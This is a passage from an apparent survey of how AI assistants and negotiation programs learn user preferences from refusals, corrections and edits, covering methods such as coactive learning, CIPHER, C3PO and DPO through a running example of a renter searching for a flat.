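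However, the comparison puts asking at some disadvantage, because the rules of Ask-before-Plan forbid questions about trade-offs or exact limits. The agent could not ask, for example, "Would you accept more cuisines if the meals were cheaper?" The result shows that reactions to plans are more useful than answers about single attributes, but not that they are more useful than answers to a well-chosen question about a trade-off.

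Trade-off Probing came second mainly because the agent often tested the wrong trade-off. It ended with a meaningful trade-off in only 28 of the 88 tasks, and in those its precision was 20.4, compared with 15.1 for Exception Probing. A second planner, GPT-6 Luna, also did better with Trade-off Probing's requests, finding an acceptable plan in 40% of tasks, compared with 34% using Exception Probing's.

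One of the travel tasks shows how a test can mislead the agent. A couple want a three-day trip from Newark to Savannah and ask for restaurants that list at most two cuisines on average. They would accept more cuisines in exchange for cheaper meals. About 7.4 million plans are possible and 51,915 are acceptable to them, but the original request allows only seven of the acceptable ones. Ask-before-Plan used all ten of its questions without changing anything.

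In Trade-off Probing, the agent guessed that the couple would accept more cuisines in exchange for better-rated restaurants. When they chose the higher-rated of two plans, the agent added that trade-off to the request. But the restaurants in that plan were also cheaper, averaging about $51 a meal compared with $64. The agent had changed two things at once and attributed the couple's choice to the wrong one. An assistant that offers the renter a cheaper flat in a nicer area could make the same mistake.

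#### Checking the simulated user against people

These results all depend on whether the simulated user's judgements are realistic. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 students to make choices on behalf of travellers described in short profiles. For each of six trips, each student chose between a plan that met the original request and one that broke it. In half the cases, the second plan compensated with something the traveller cared about. In the other half, it was a decoy that offered something the profile described as unimportant.

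For each of the six real trade-offs, six to eight of the ten students who saw it chose the plan outside the request, compared with zero to five of ten for the decoys. Most students agreed with the simulated user in 11 of the 12 cases, and they split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time, the highest rate any fixed set of answers could have reached given how often the students disagreed with each other.

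This is good support for the way the simulated user weighs one attribute against another. It is weaker support for the rest of the simulated user, because the students had the traveller's priorities written in front of them and none of the plans violated a deal-breaker. The study also does not show that real travellers have stable preferences of this kind. The researchers acknowledge that people may change their minds as they see more options, which their simulated user never does.

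### Shopping agents that keep track of what is negotiable

The profiles in RealWorldShop divide a shopper's requirements, on matters such as budget, compatibility and brand, into hard, soft and negotiable ones. The assistant sees only part of the profile and must infer the rest from the conversation. Yang and colleagues found that existing assistants often wrote sensible replies but lost track of what the shopper had already told them. Scores for keeping track averaged 0.23 out of 2 in sessions that shoppers left early, compared with 0.98 in other sessions. Scores for asking clarifying questions differed much less, averaging 1.25 in sessions left early and 1.43 in the others.

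The researchers then built an assistant that keeps an explicit record of current constraints, confirmed preferences and rejected options. When a shopper changes a requirement, the assistant marks any decisions that depended on it as out of date, and a final check blocks recommendations that conflict with the record. In sessions where shoppers rejected a recommendation, the assistant's success rate was 78%, compared with 50% for the same underlying model without the shopping training and these controls. Without the component that maintains the record, overall success fell from 82% to 61%.

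Recording the renter's commute as "negotiable" would leave out most of what she revealed. She will accept ten more minutes for £250 less, but not twenty for £600 less. A trade-off in the ReSHAPE form can store the first answer, but the assistant also needs to keep the refused offers and their terms. Otherwise it can't tell whether a new flat is better than one she has already turned down.

### Refusals from someone with a reason to mislead

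Researchers have built negotiation programs to infer the other side's priorities for decades, and many of these programs learn from the offers they receive. *ChargingBoul* (2025), for instance, describes a competition program that updates its estimate of an opponent's preferences with each new bid. An offer is informative because the opponent has to be willing to honour it, whereas a refusal doesn't commit the opponent to anything.

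The price-negotiation program in Arnold (2026), *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, takes the opposite approach. It narrows its estimate of what an opponent will pay only when the opponent rejects a price, and it ignores counteroffers. It treats a rejected price as a verified bound, just as the renter's first refusal put the value of a minute above £10. Against 11 kinds of simulated opponent, the program's average negotiation score was −0.251 with its opponent models' estimates and −0.262 with fixed assumptions, a difference within the noise.

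A rejected price is a true bound only if the opponent accepts every deal that would benefit it. The simulated opponents in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, don't. Their chance of accepting an offer is, leaving out the terms for how the other side has been conceding,

$$P(\text{accept}) = \mathbf{1}[\Delta \ge 0]\;\sigma\Big(\alpha\Delta + \beta\kappa - \gamma\big(1-\sqrt{k/K}\big)\Big)$$

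where Δ is how far the offer beats the opponent's private limit, κ is its urgency, and k is the current round out of K. The first factor is 0 if the offer breaks the limit and 1 otherwise. The function σ again turns a number into a probability, and α, β and γ are positive constants. An opponent with plenty of time may therefore refuse a price that it would accept near the deadline.

So a refusal is stronger evidence that an offer is unacceptable when it comes later. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an opponent can accept a price, and that an opponent who can accept it would still refuse 80% of the time in the first round and 20% in the last. A refusal in the first round raises the probability that the price is unacceptable from 50% to only 56%, while a refusal in the last round raises it to 83%. Walking out is even stronger evidence, because these opponents walk out only when an offer breaks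 their limit.

In each round, the 13 language models in the test had to report their beliefs about the opponent. For every leading model, the error in those beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds. They were particularly inaccurate in judging whether the opponent was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, a distinction needed to decide how seriously to take a refusal.

Better estimates of the other side's priorities may not be enough to get a better deal, either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over the ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. In some trials, they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. The models interpreted the list correctly and mentioned it early in their reasoning, but they often used it to give the other side what it wanted without asking for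 anything in return. When only the seller had a list of the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one.

Words can help explain a refusal, as they did when the renter said "too expensive". *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) combines what negotiators say with what they offer, in a six-party negotiation over a sports facility. The program starts with many hypotheses about how much each opponent cares about each issue. A language model picks out statements of support or opposition, and the program uses these and the opponent's offers to update the probability of each hypothesis. The average squared error in its estimates was 159, compared with 189 when it used offers alone. When all six parties used the method, they reached unanimous agreement in 62% of trials,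 compared with 56% when they used offers alone.

Konishi and colleagues assume that what opponents say is broadly true, and leave bluffing to later work. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) includes a party that violates this assumption. It has false priorities and instructions to keep its words and votes consistent with them, but it benefits only if the negotiation fails. A program that learned from this party's refusals could infer detailed and coherent preferences that the party doesn't have.

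One alternative is to let negotiators declare their deal-breakers. In simulations by Vente and colleagues, a program could attach a constraint to a counteroffer, ruling out one option on one issue. Over about a million negotiations, this substantially reduced the number of messages, especially when no deal was possible, and the agreements were no worse. But the programs declared only real constraints. A negotiator free to lie could declare a false deal-breaker to win a better price, much as the buyer did when she refused to pay £50.

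## What a correction teaches and how far it applies

When the renter turned down flats A and B, the assistant learned what she would not take, but not what she wanted instead. Her correction was more useful. When the assistant summed up her search as a flat for less than £1,900 near the centre, she replied, "Not the centre. Close to my office." This gave the assistant a second version of the summary that she preferred to the first, and showed the direction of the change, away from the centre and towards her office.

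### Turning a correction into new weights

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) shows how a system can learn from corrections. In each round, the system offers whatever scores highest under its current weights, and the person responds with something better, though not necessarily the best possible. Someone might fix a few phrases in a machine translation and leave the rest clumsy, or skip a recommended film and rent another they found while browsing.

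The utility of an option y is again a weighted sum, w · φ(y), where φ(y) lists the option's attributes and w lists the weights. If the system offered the original version, its weights must have scored that version at least as high as the revised one. The person disagrees, so the system's error is

$$\ell(w) = w \cdot \varphi(\text{original}) - w \cdot \varphi(\text{revised})$$

The error falls fastest if the weights move against its derivative, which is φ(original) − φ(revised). A step of size one in that direction gives the coactive learning update:

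$$w \leftarrow w + \varphi(\text{revised}) - \varphi(\text{original})$$

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021), which is about teaching robots, derives the same rule from the derivative of a loss.

For the renter, suppose the assistant describes a summary by three attributes, each 1 if the summary includes a request for it and 0 if not. Suppose also that the assistant has learned the weights in the first row from earlier conversations.

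| | Central | Near her office | Under £1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original summary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Revised summary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Revised minus original | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights after | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Before the correction, the original summary scored 1.5 and the revised one scored 1. Afterwards, the original scored 0.5 and the revised one scored 2. The weight on the rent limit stayed the same because both versions include it.

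If she had only said "no" to the summary, the assistant could have subtracted the original's attributes but would have had none to add. The weight on the rent limit would have fallen to −0.5, and the assistant would have started to favour flats that cost more than £1,900. An earlier assistant made the same error when it moved a renter away from her office because she found a flat too expensive. A correction avoids this error by showing which attributes the person changed.

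After the update, the weight on the centre is 0, so the assistant treats a central location as neither good nor bad, even though she said she did not want one. The rule uses only the difference between the two versions, not how strongly she worded her objection.

What the assistant can learn from a correction also depends on which attributes of the flats it records. If the assistant has no record of how far each flat is from her office, it can learn from her correction that she dislikes the centre, but not why. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) addresses this by combining coactive learning with critiques, so that a user can point out a feature the system lacks.

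### How fast the errors shrink

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure a system's performance by its *average regret*, the gap in utility between the best available option y* and the option y that the system offered, averaged over T rounds:

$$\text{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u(y_t^*) - u(y_t)\big)$$

How fast this falls depends on how much each correction improves on the original. They call feedback *α-informative* if the revised version ȳ closes at least a fraction α of the gap:

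$$u(\bar{y}_t) - u(y_t) \ge \alpha\big(u(y_t^*) - u(y_t)\big) - \xi_t$$

If the best flat would be worth £400 a month more to the renter than the one on offer, and her correction leads to a flat worth £100 more, α is 0.25. The term ξ allows for corrections that improve too little or make things worse. For a system that starts with all its weights at zero, the average regret then obeys

$$\text{REG}_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\bar{\xi} + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

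where ξ̄ is the average of the ξ terms over the T rounds, w* stands for the person's true weights, ‖w*‖ is their length as a vector, and R is the greatest length that an attribute list can have.

The proof compares the length of the system's weight vector w with the product w · w* as the corrections accumulate. Because the system always offers the option it scores highest, each correction adds at most 4R² to the squared length, so after T rounds the length is at most 2R√T. The product grows in each round by exactly the utility that the correction gained. It can't exceed the lengths of w and w* multiplied together, so the corrections can gain at most 2R√T‖w*‖ in total. Since each correction gains at least a fraction α of the regret, apart from the slips, dividing by α and T gives the bound.

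If the person never makes a mistake, quadrupling the number of corrections halves the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no method can guarantee a faster rate in general. If she keeps making mistakes, however, more data of the same quality won't remove the first term.

The system never needs to know α. Weak corrections can also work better than the bound suggests. In a simulated search task, corrections that only had to close a tenth of the gap led to more regret than perfect corrections, but far less than ten times as much. On film ratings, regret fell substantially within some tens of recommendations. But a program generated these corrections from stored ratings, so the tests show that the update works when someone supplies better options, but don't show that people reliably supply them.

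Better evidence comes from 16 students who each used Google to answer ten questions. Shivaswamy and Joachims treated their clicks as corrections. If a student saw results A, B, C and D and clicked on B and D, the revised ranking was B, D, A, C. Five people judged the results, and by their judgments the revised ranking was better than the one shown for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. In most other cases, the clicks had not changed the order. The corrections were still accurate when students unknowingly received Google's top ten in reverse order. So a behavioural log can also contain corrections, if it records which options were shown.

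### What people leave alone

Corrections take effort, and people usually change no more than they need to. Robotics researchers built this into their models early on. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy et al., 2017), people could push a robot arm while it carried out a task. A conventional robot would give way and then return to its planned path, but this one used the push to revise its estimate of what the person wanted, so someone who pushed the arm towards the table would not have to keep holding it there. Its update also moves the weights by the difference in attributes between the corrected path and the original.

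In their model, a push has a cost, so a person pushes only as hard as the improvement is worth to her. The same idea fits the formula of Jeon and colleagues, if we subtract the effort of a revision from its utility:

$$P(\text{revised}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\,u(\text{revised}) - \text{effort}\,]\big)$$

A person who weighs effort in this way will often stop at a version that is better but not ideal, so α will be small. She will also leave faults that aren't worth fixing.

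The renter left "less than £1,900" uncorrected in the assistant's summary. Suppose the assistant was 70% sure of that limit beforehand, and that she would correct a wrong limit 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her silence raises its confidence only to 80%. If she would correct a wrong limit 90% of the time, her silence would raise it to 96%.

Many people don't read carefully. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked people to revise ten AI-written summaries for either children watching television or busy managers. Of the 64 who finished, 18 took less than five minutes, too little time to read everything. Another 16 made no changes to the first summary, which the researchers assumed always needed some. They excluded both groups, leaving 30 people. Cutting sentences without rewriting anything was common among those 30.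 The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged summary could mean either that it was good or that the participant had made little effort.

### When the assistant makes the revision

In a chat, people often say what is wrong and leave the assistant to produce the new version. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this goes wrong. The model may ignore the correction and repeat its mistake, damage something that was right, or make the requested change and then introduce new errors in what follows.

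To measure each failure separately, the researchers used logic puzzles in which a model fills in a grid, such as who lives in which house and what they drink. After each attempt, a program listed up to four wrong cells with their correct values. The researchers tested three small open models over ten rounds and compared each attempt with the next.

The models kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one attempt to the next, though even a 5% loss per round could mean checking the whole answer again each time. As the conversation went on, they tended to fix a smaller share of the errors named in the feedback, and the share of unnamed errors they fixed eventually dropped below 10%. Removing the earlier conversation made the models worse at keeping correct cells, but two of the three became better at fixing unnamed errors. A long history seems to encourage models to copy their previous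 answer, including its mistakes.

Choi and colleagues propose letting the user edit the answer directly. She changes the faulty words and deletes whatever depended on them, and the model continues from that point without seeing the old version. They tested this on mathematics and science questions, with the same language model writing the feedback and making the edits. The table shows the share of questions the models had answered correctly by the last round.

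| Questions and model | First attempt | Feedback as a message | Edited answer sent as a message | Edited in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 86% | 86% | 93% |
| Mathematics, Gemma-3-4B | 49% | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| Science, Gemma-3-4B | 6% | 27% | 52% | 53% |

On the science questions, most of the benefit came from showing the model exactly where and how to change its answer. Removing the old version helped further, but only slightly for Gemma. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the best current models ignore corrections.

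Fifteen researchers used a model to summarise papers they knew well. They rated editing in place above sending messages on all five questions, and the largest difference was in how tired they felt. Some complained of the same problems, saying that messages led the model to change parts they hadn't mentioned and undo edits they had already accepted. But editing in place requires knowing the right words. The participants rated a combination of the two highest, and several described using messages to restructure a summary and direct edits to polish it.

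A system that learns preferences from revisions should distinguish the changes the user requested from those the assistant introduced. Suppose the assistant rewrites the renter's summary as "a one-bedroom flat close to your office" and drops the rent limit by accident. If she doesn't notice, the coactive update will subtract 1 from the weight on the limit, as if she had asked to remove it. The system should therefore compare each revision with what the user requested. When she edits the text herself, it can skip this comparison because all the changes are hers.

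### Turning edits into written preferences

Someone who edits an email draft before sending it creates an original and a revised version without extra work. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) used such edits to learn preferences as short descriptions, such as "bullet points, brief". They call the general approach PRELUDE and their algorithm CIPHER.

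When the user requests a new text, CIPHER converts the source material into an embedding and uses it to find her past requests with the most similar material. It retrieves the preferences it stored for those requests, and a language model combines them into one description and writes a draft to match. If the user changes the draft very little, CIPHER stores the description it just used. If she changes more, the language model writes a new description to explain her edits, and CIPHER stores that instead.

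CIPHER never changes the model's weights, and the user can read and correct a stored preference. But it treats a nearly untouched draft as confirmation that its description of the preference was right, so it could keep reusing a wrong one if the user rarely bothers to edit.

Gao and colleagues measured success by the number of tokens (pieces of words) the user had to insert, delete or replace. GPT-4 played the user for 200 summaries and 200 emails. Its preferences depended on the source, so news stories had to become playful tales for young children and encyclopaedia articles bullet points. CIPHER received the document but was not told what kind of source it came from.

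| Method | Edits to summaries (tokens) | Edits to emails (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all texts, learned from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for all texts, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Learning one preference for all summaries was worse than learning nothing, probably because a style that suited one source was badly wrong for another. Even CIPHER often chose the wrong style. For summaries, the description it used was closer to the correct preference than to any other in only 48% of rounds, compared with 20% by chance.

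These results are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 both wrote the drafts and simulated the user. Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit 20 finished summaries. The editors changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's output and 98 in drafts based on the true preference. But the researchers told the editors which preference to apply, so the test doesn't show whether CIPHER can learn what a real person wants.

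Gröner and Chiou came closer to testing that. They compared a system that learned nothing with two simplified learners, one that saw the user's last five edits and one that kept a running list of her preferences. Neither looked for similar contexts as CIPHER does, but each participant wrote for only one audience. With GPT-4o as the user, both learners produced better summaries after a single edit and then stopped improving. With people, only the running list led to significant improvement. But just eight people used that version, and all seemed to be simply cutting sentences, so Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result and conclude that neither learner benefited people.

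The simulated user was easier to learn from because it made larger and more consistent changes. When the audience was children, its revised summaries averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. The running list also left out important details. In one case, GPT-4o correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly" but recorded neither the old length nor the new one, and later summaries did not get shorter.

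Later work has also trained models on edits. An edit can serve as a preference pair, an example to imitate, or a measure of how much work the draft left to the user. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways of training on edits and finds that none is always best, though a simple combination of methods performed best in both domains it tested.

### "Shorter, please"

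Suppose the renter asks the assistant to write to a letting agent, reads the draft and says, "Shorter, please." She might mean this email, all emails to letting agents, or everything the assistant writes for her. Her correction shows how to change the draft but leaves open its *scope*, the set of future requests to which it applies. If the assistant assumes too narrow a scope, she has to repeat herself, but if it assumes too broad a scope, it may write too briefly elsewhere, such as in a reply to a long letter from her father.

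Later behaviour can help the assistant decide how widely a correction applies, though slowly. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that she wants all her emails shorter. It then writes a long email to a friend, and she sends it unchanged. If she would have trimmed it 40% of the time under the general rule, and never under the narrow one, the probability of the general rule falls only to 38%. An untouched draft is weak evidence about scope, just as it is about quality. Asking "Just this one, or all of them?" would be more informative and would take her only a few seconds.

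Models can apply feedback too broadly even when it states when it applies. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." With such an instruction in the prompt, the model tended to follow it in other situations too.

Their solution, called C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data of three kinds. For feedback that asks for code without explanations in answers to Python questions, GPT-4 writes requests where the feedback applies, such as one for a basic queue in Python. It also writes requests that look similar but fall outside the scope, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The researchers add unrelated requests, on subjects such as the Haitian revolution. The model answers all of them, then revises only its answers to the requests within scope. Training minimises

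$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{similar but out of scope})$$

The first term uses DPO to favour the revised answers over the originals. The other two use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers, to keep its original behaviour everywhere else. The λs weight these two terms.

The table gives results for a small model, Mistral-7B, averaged over 100 pieces of feedback. For in-scope requests, a higher score means the model followed the feedback more closely than before. For other requests, a lower score is better because the model should not have changed. The combined score gives the two equal weight.

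| Method | Change in scope | Change out of scope | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| DPO on in-scope requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Asking the model to first consider whether the feedback applied made it more cautious everywhere, including where it should have followed the feedback. C3PO made the model follow feedback somewhat less where it applied, but reduced unwanted changes elsewhere by much more. However, it relies on GPT-4 to work out when the feedback applies, and the feedback it was given usually states this. A correction like "Shorter, please" would give GPT-4 no basis for deciding which requests it applies to.

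### Inferring the context from past corrections

When people don't say how far their feedback applies, an assistant has to infer this from the circumstances in which they gave it. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 756 simulated conversation histories. In one, a researcher wants her paper to emphasise classical methods when she works with Dr Chen, who has disagreed with her about newer ones, and computational methods when she works with Dr Park, who favours them. She never states either preference outright, but in each conversation she keeps pointing out problems until the assistant gets the answer right.

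Each model received eight past conversations and a new request, and had to predict what the user would want this time. Some users preferred the opposite in another context, and some had changed their minds. The researchers split each preference into separate requirements and measured each model's precision and recall in identifying them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. Its scores rose to 69.6% and 84.5% when it received only the conversations that shared the new request's context. The other models also improved substantially, so much of the difficulty lay in picking the relevant conversations. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% of the errors came from using a preference that belonged to a different context. Llama 3.1 405B more often ignored the history and guessed from the new request.

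Summaries of past conversations helped the weaker models but did little for the strongest, some of which they slightly hurt. The summaries mostly helped models find more of the user's requirements rather than leave out irrelevant ones. An assistant that notes only "prefers short emails" may lose the fact that the user was talking about a letting agent.

All ten models in the test are now old, and language models wrote both sides of the conversations. The researchers also made sure that every preference could be inferred from the feedback, which might not be true of a real person's corrections.

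### Remembering a preference at all

An assistant can also fail because it doesn't use what it knows. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a test in which the user states or reveals a preference, talks about other things, and then asks a question whose obvious answer would violate it. For example, a user says she doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The test has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions, each in three versions that reveal the preference differently.

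After only ten unrelated exchanges, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences fixed many of these failures. On restaurant questions, the reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91% and o1-preview's from 50% to 98%, so both models could use the preference but often didn't without a reminder. After 300 exchanges, o1-preview still scored 98% with the reminder, but Gemini scored only 5%.

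In one version of the test, the user never states the preference and only accepts or rejects options the assistant offers. Even with the reminder, models generally found these implicit preferences harder to follow than stated ones. An assistant should therefore put the preference it infers from a rejection into words, for example by asking "So you'd rather avoid live music?", while the user can still confirm it.

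These scores also come from an earlier generation of models, but newer assistants with long-term memory have a related problem. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether they remember how a user wants them to interact, as opposed to what content she likes. Three systems that search a store of past messages or notes rarely retrieved a preference that applied to the task, even when every store contained one. Memory kept as a file did better, supplying an applicable preference in 60 of 111 cases. Similarity search may suit these preferences poorly, since a new request for a letter to the council doesn't look much like an earlier correction such as "Shorter, please."

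### Knowing when to set a preference aside

PrefEval rewards a model for following the user's preference, so a model that always followed it would do well. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether current models can also tell when a preference should *not* decide the answer. Each of its 1,227 pairs combines one preference and one request with two situations. In one pair, the user is at a market and wants advice on what to order. Her stored preference is to drink only hand-poured single-origin coffee. She can afford it in the first situation, but in the second, the credit on her wristband will cover only coffee from the self-service urn.

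The models took the test twice, first by choosing among four prepared replies and then by writing their own. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both situations | Followed the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
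| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the correct reply for both coffee situations. When it wrote its own answer to the second, it told the user to skip the urn and buy a coffee at another shop later. This advice suited her preference but didn't answer her question.

Shortening the list of stored preferences from sixteen to five made no consistent difference to how well the models chose between replies. Telling the models that a preference can be true but not apply helped somewhat. With that instruction, GPT-6 Astra followed the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs and wrote two suitable answers in 27%. A relevance filter would not solve the problem, because the preference is on topic in both situations. One such filter marked it as relevant to both in 98.6% of pairs.

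The test may be somewhat harsh on cautious models. Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which an answer offered one option that followed the preference and another that didn't, without choosing between them. That rule is fair when the situation makes clear whether the preference applies, as it does with the wristband. But when the assistant can't tell how far "Shorter, please" applies, it may do best to offer the renter both a short draft and a longer one, and it could learn something about the scope from her choice.

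## Training language models on rejected and corrected answers

CIPHER learns from an edit by writing a note, without changing the language model. A developer with complaints from thousands of users can retrain the model so that it stops making the same mistakes with everyone. A popular method for this is DPO, but it needs both a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and a complaint usually identifies only the rejected one.

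### How DPO learns from a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to simplify an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, developers first train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers, to agree with people's comparisons. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly without drifting too far from where it started. In symbols, they maximise

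$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here r is the reward for answer y to request x, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. D_KL measures how much the two models differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. This β is different from the one in Jeon and colleagues' formula, which measured how consistently a person chooses.

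For any reward, the model that maximises this expression has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the model:

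$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now suppose a person compares a better answer y_w with a worse one y_l. The usual assumption is that she prefers y_w with probability σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), which is what Jeon and colleagues' formula gives for a choice between two options. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from the other. That leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

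$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Here s(y) is the part of the reward that remains once Z(x) has gone:

$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training averages the loss over all the pairs. Each step makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, with a weight that is larger when the model has the two in the wrong order. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Suppose training then makes each token of a 300-token better answer about 5% more likely, and each token of an equally long worse answer about 5% less likely. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05, and the pair has little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

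### The missing half of the pair

Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian lasagne and replies to the recipe, "There's beef in this." The developer has the request and a rejected answer, but not a better one. Even a correction such as "Use lentils" doesn't include a whole recipe.

Using the assistant's next answer after a complaint as the preferred answer in training is risky, because it may be no better than the rejected one. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare assistants' answers before and after a complaint. Even when its input included the complaint, the reward model scored the later answer higher in only 58% of LMSYS cases and 74% of WildChat cases. Newer assistants probably improve on a rejected answer more often. Conversations in which the user ended up satisfied are a safer source, but they are so rare that DRIFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses its 491 examples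 only as a warm-up.

#### Rewriting the answer to suit the user

In WildFeedback, GPT-4 summarises the preference behind a user's complaint, such as "the user prefers concise answers", and then writes a new answer with that summary as an instruction. Shi and colleagues paired each new answer with the one that drew the complaint, treating the new answer as the better of the two, and made 20,281 pairs. They also made smaller sets, of roughly 9,000 to 11,500 pairs, in which the model to be trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. These smaller models followed the summaries only about half the time, compared with over 70% for GPT-4, so the researchers discarded the pairs in which the model had not followed the summary.

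They compared this data with UltraFeedback, a collection of requests for which GPT-4, not a user, decides which answer is better. The table gives results for training on GPT-4's answers. In both tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model compares the trained model's answers with a fixed set. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general questions, and its score here is adjusted for length because such judges tend to favour long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems.

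| Model and test | Before training | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Phi 3, Arena-Hard | 15.4% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3, Arena-Hard | 20.6% | 32.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2, AlpacaEval 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2, Arena-Hard | 24.9% | 27.6% | 27.9% |

Training on UltraFeedback, which involves no user complaints, produces most of the same improvement. Learning from GPT-4's answers evidently helps a small model whatever the source of the requests. User feedback had its clearest advantage when Qwen 2 was trained on its own answers, scoring 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with WildFeedback and 38.3% with UltraFeedback.

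*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* calls its approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. A model uses the user's complaint to rewrite its own unsatisfactory answer, so it doesn't need a stronger model to write the preferred answer in each pair. Jin and colleagues also summarise each user's past conversations as a *persona*, a short description of what that user tends to like. They add the persona p to the request, so every probability in the DPO loss becomes π(y|x,p). The model can then learn that one user wants statistics without giving them to everyone.

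The training data came from 1,268 WildChat users. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were training. Users' complaints about ChatGPT's answers may therefore not have applied to the replacements.

OpenAI's o3 compared the trained models' answers with the original ChatGPT answers, using each user's earlier conversations as context. The overall column shows how often o3 chose the trained model's answer as the one the user would prefer. Personalisation is how often o3 rated that answer as better suited to the persona.

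| Training | Overall | Personalisation | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 38.2% | 21.3 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3% | 52.5% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 54.6% | 51.2 |
| Guided rewrites, with the persona also supplied in the test | 54.9% | 62.5% | not reported |

The complaint added 5.7 points to the overall score, but about 70% of the improvement came without it. Much of the rest of the method's success comes from filtering. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with other poor examples. Without filtering, guided rewrites improved results by only 2.5 points on the user-based tests and 3.3 on the standard ones.

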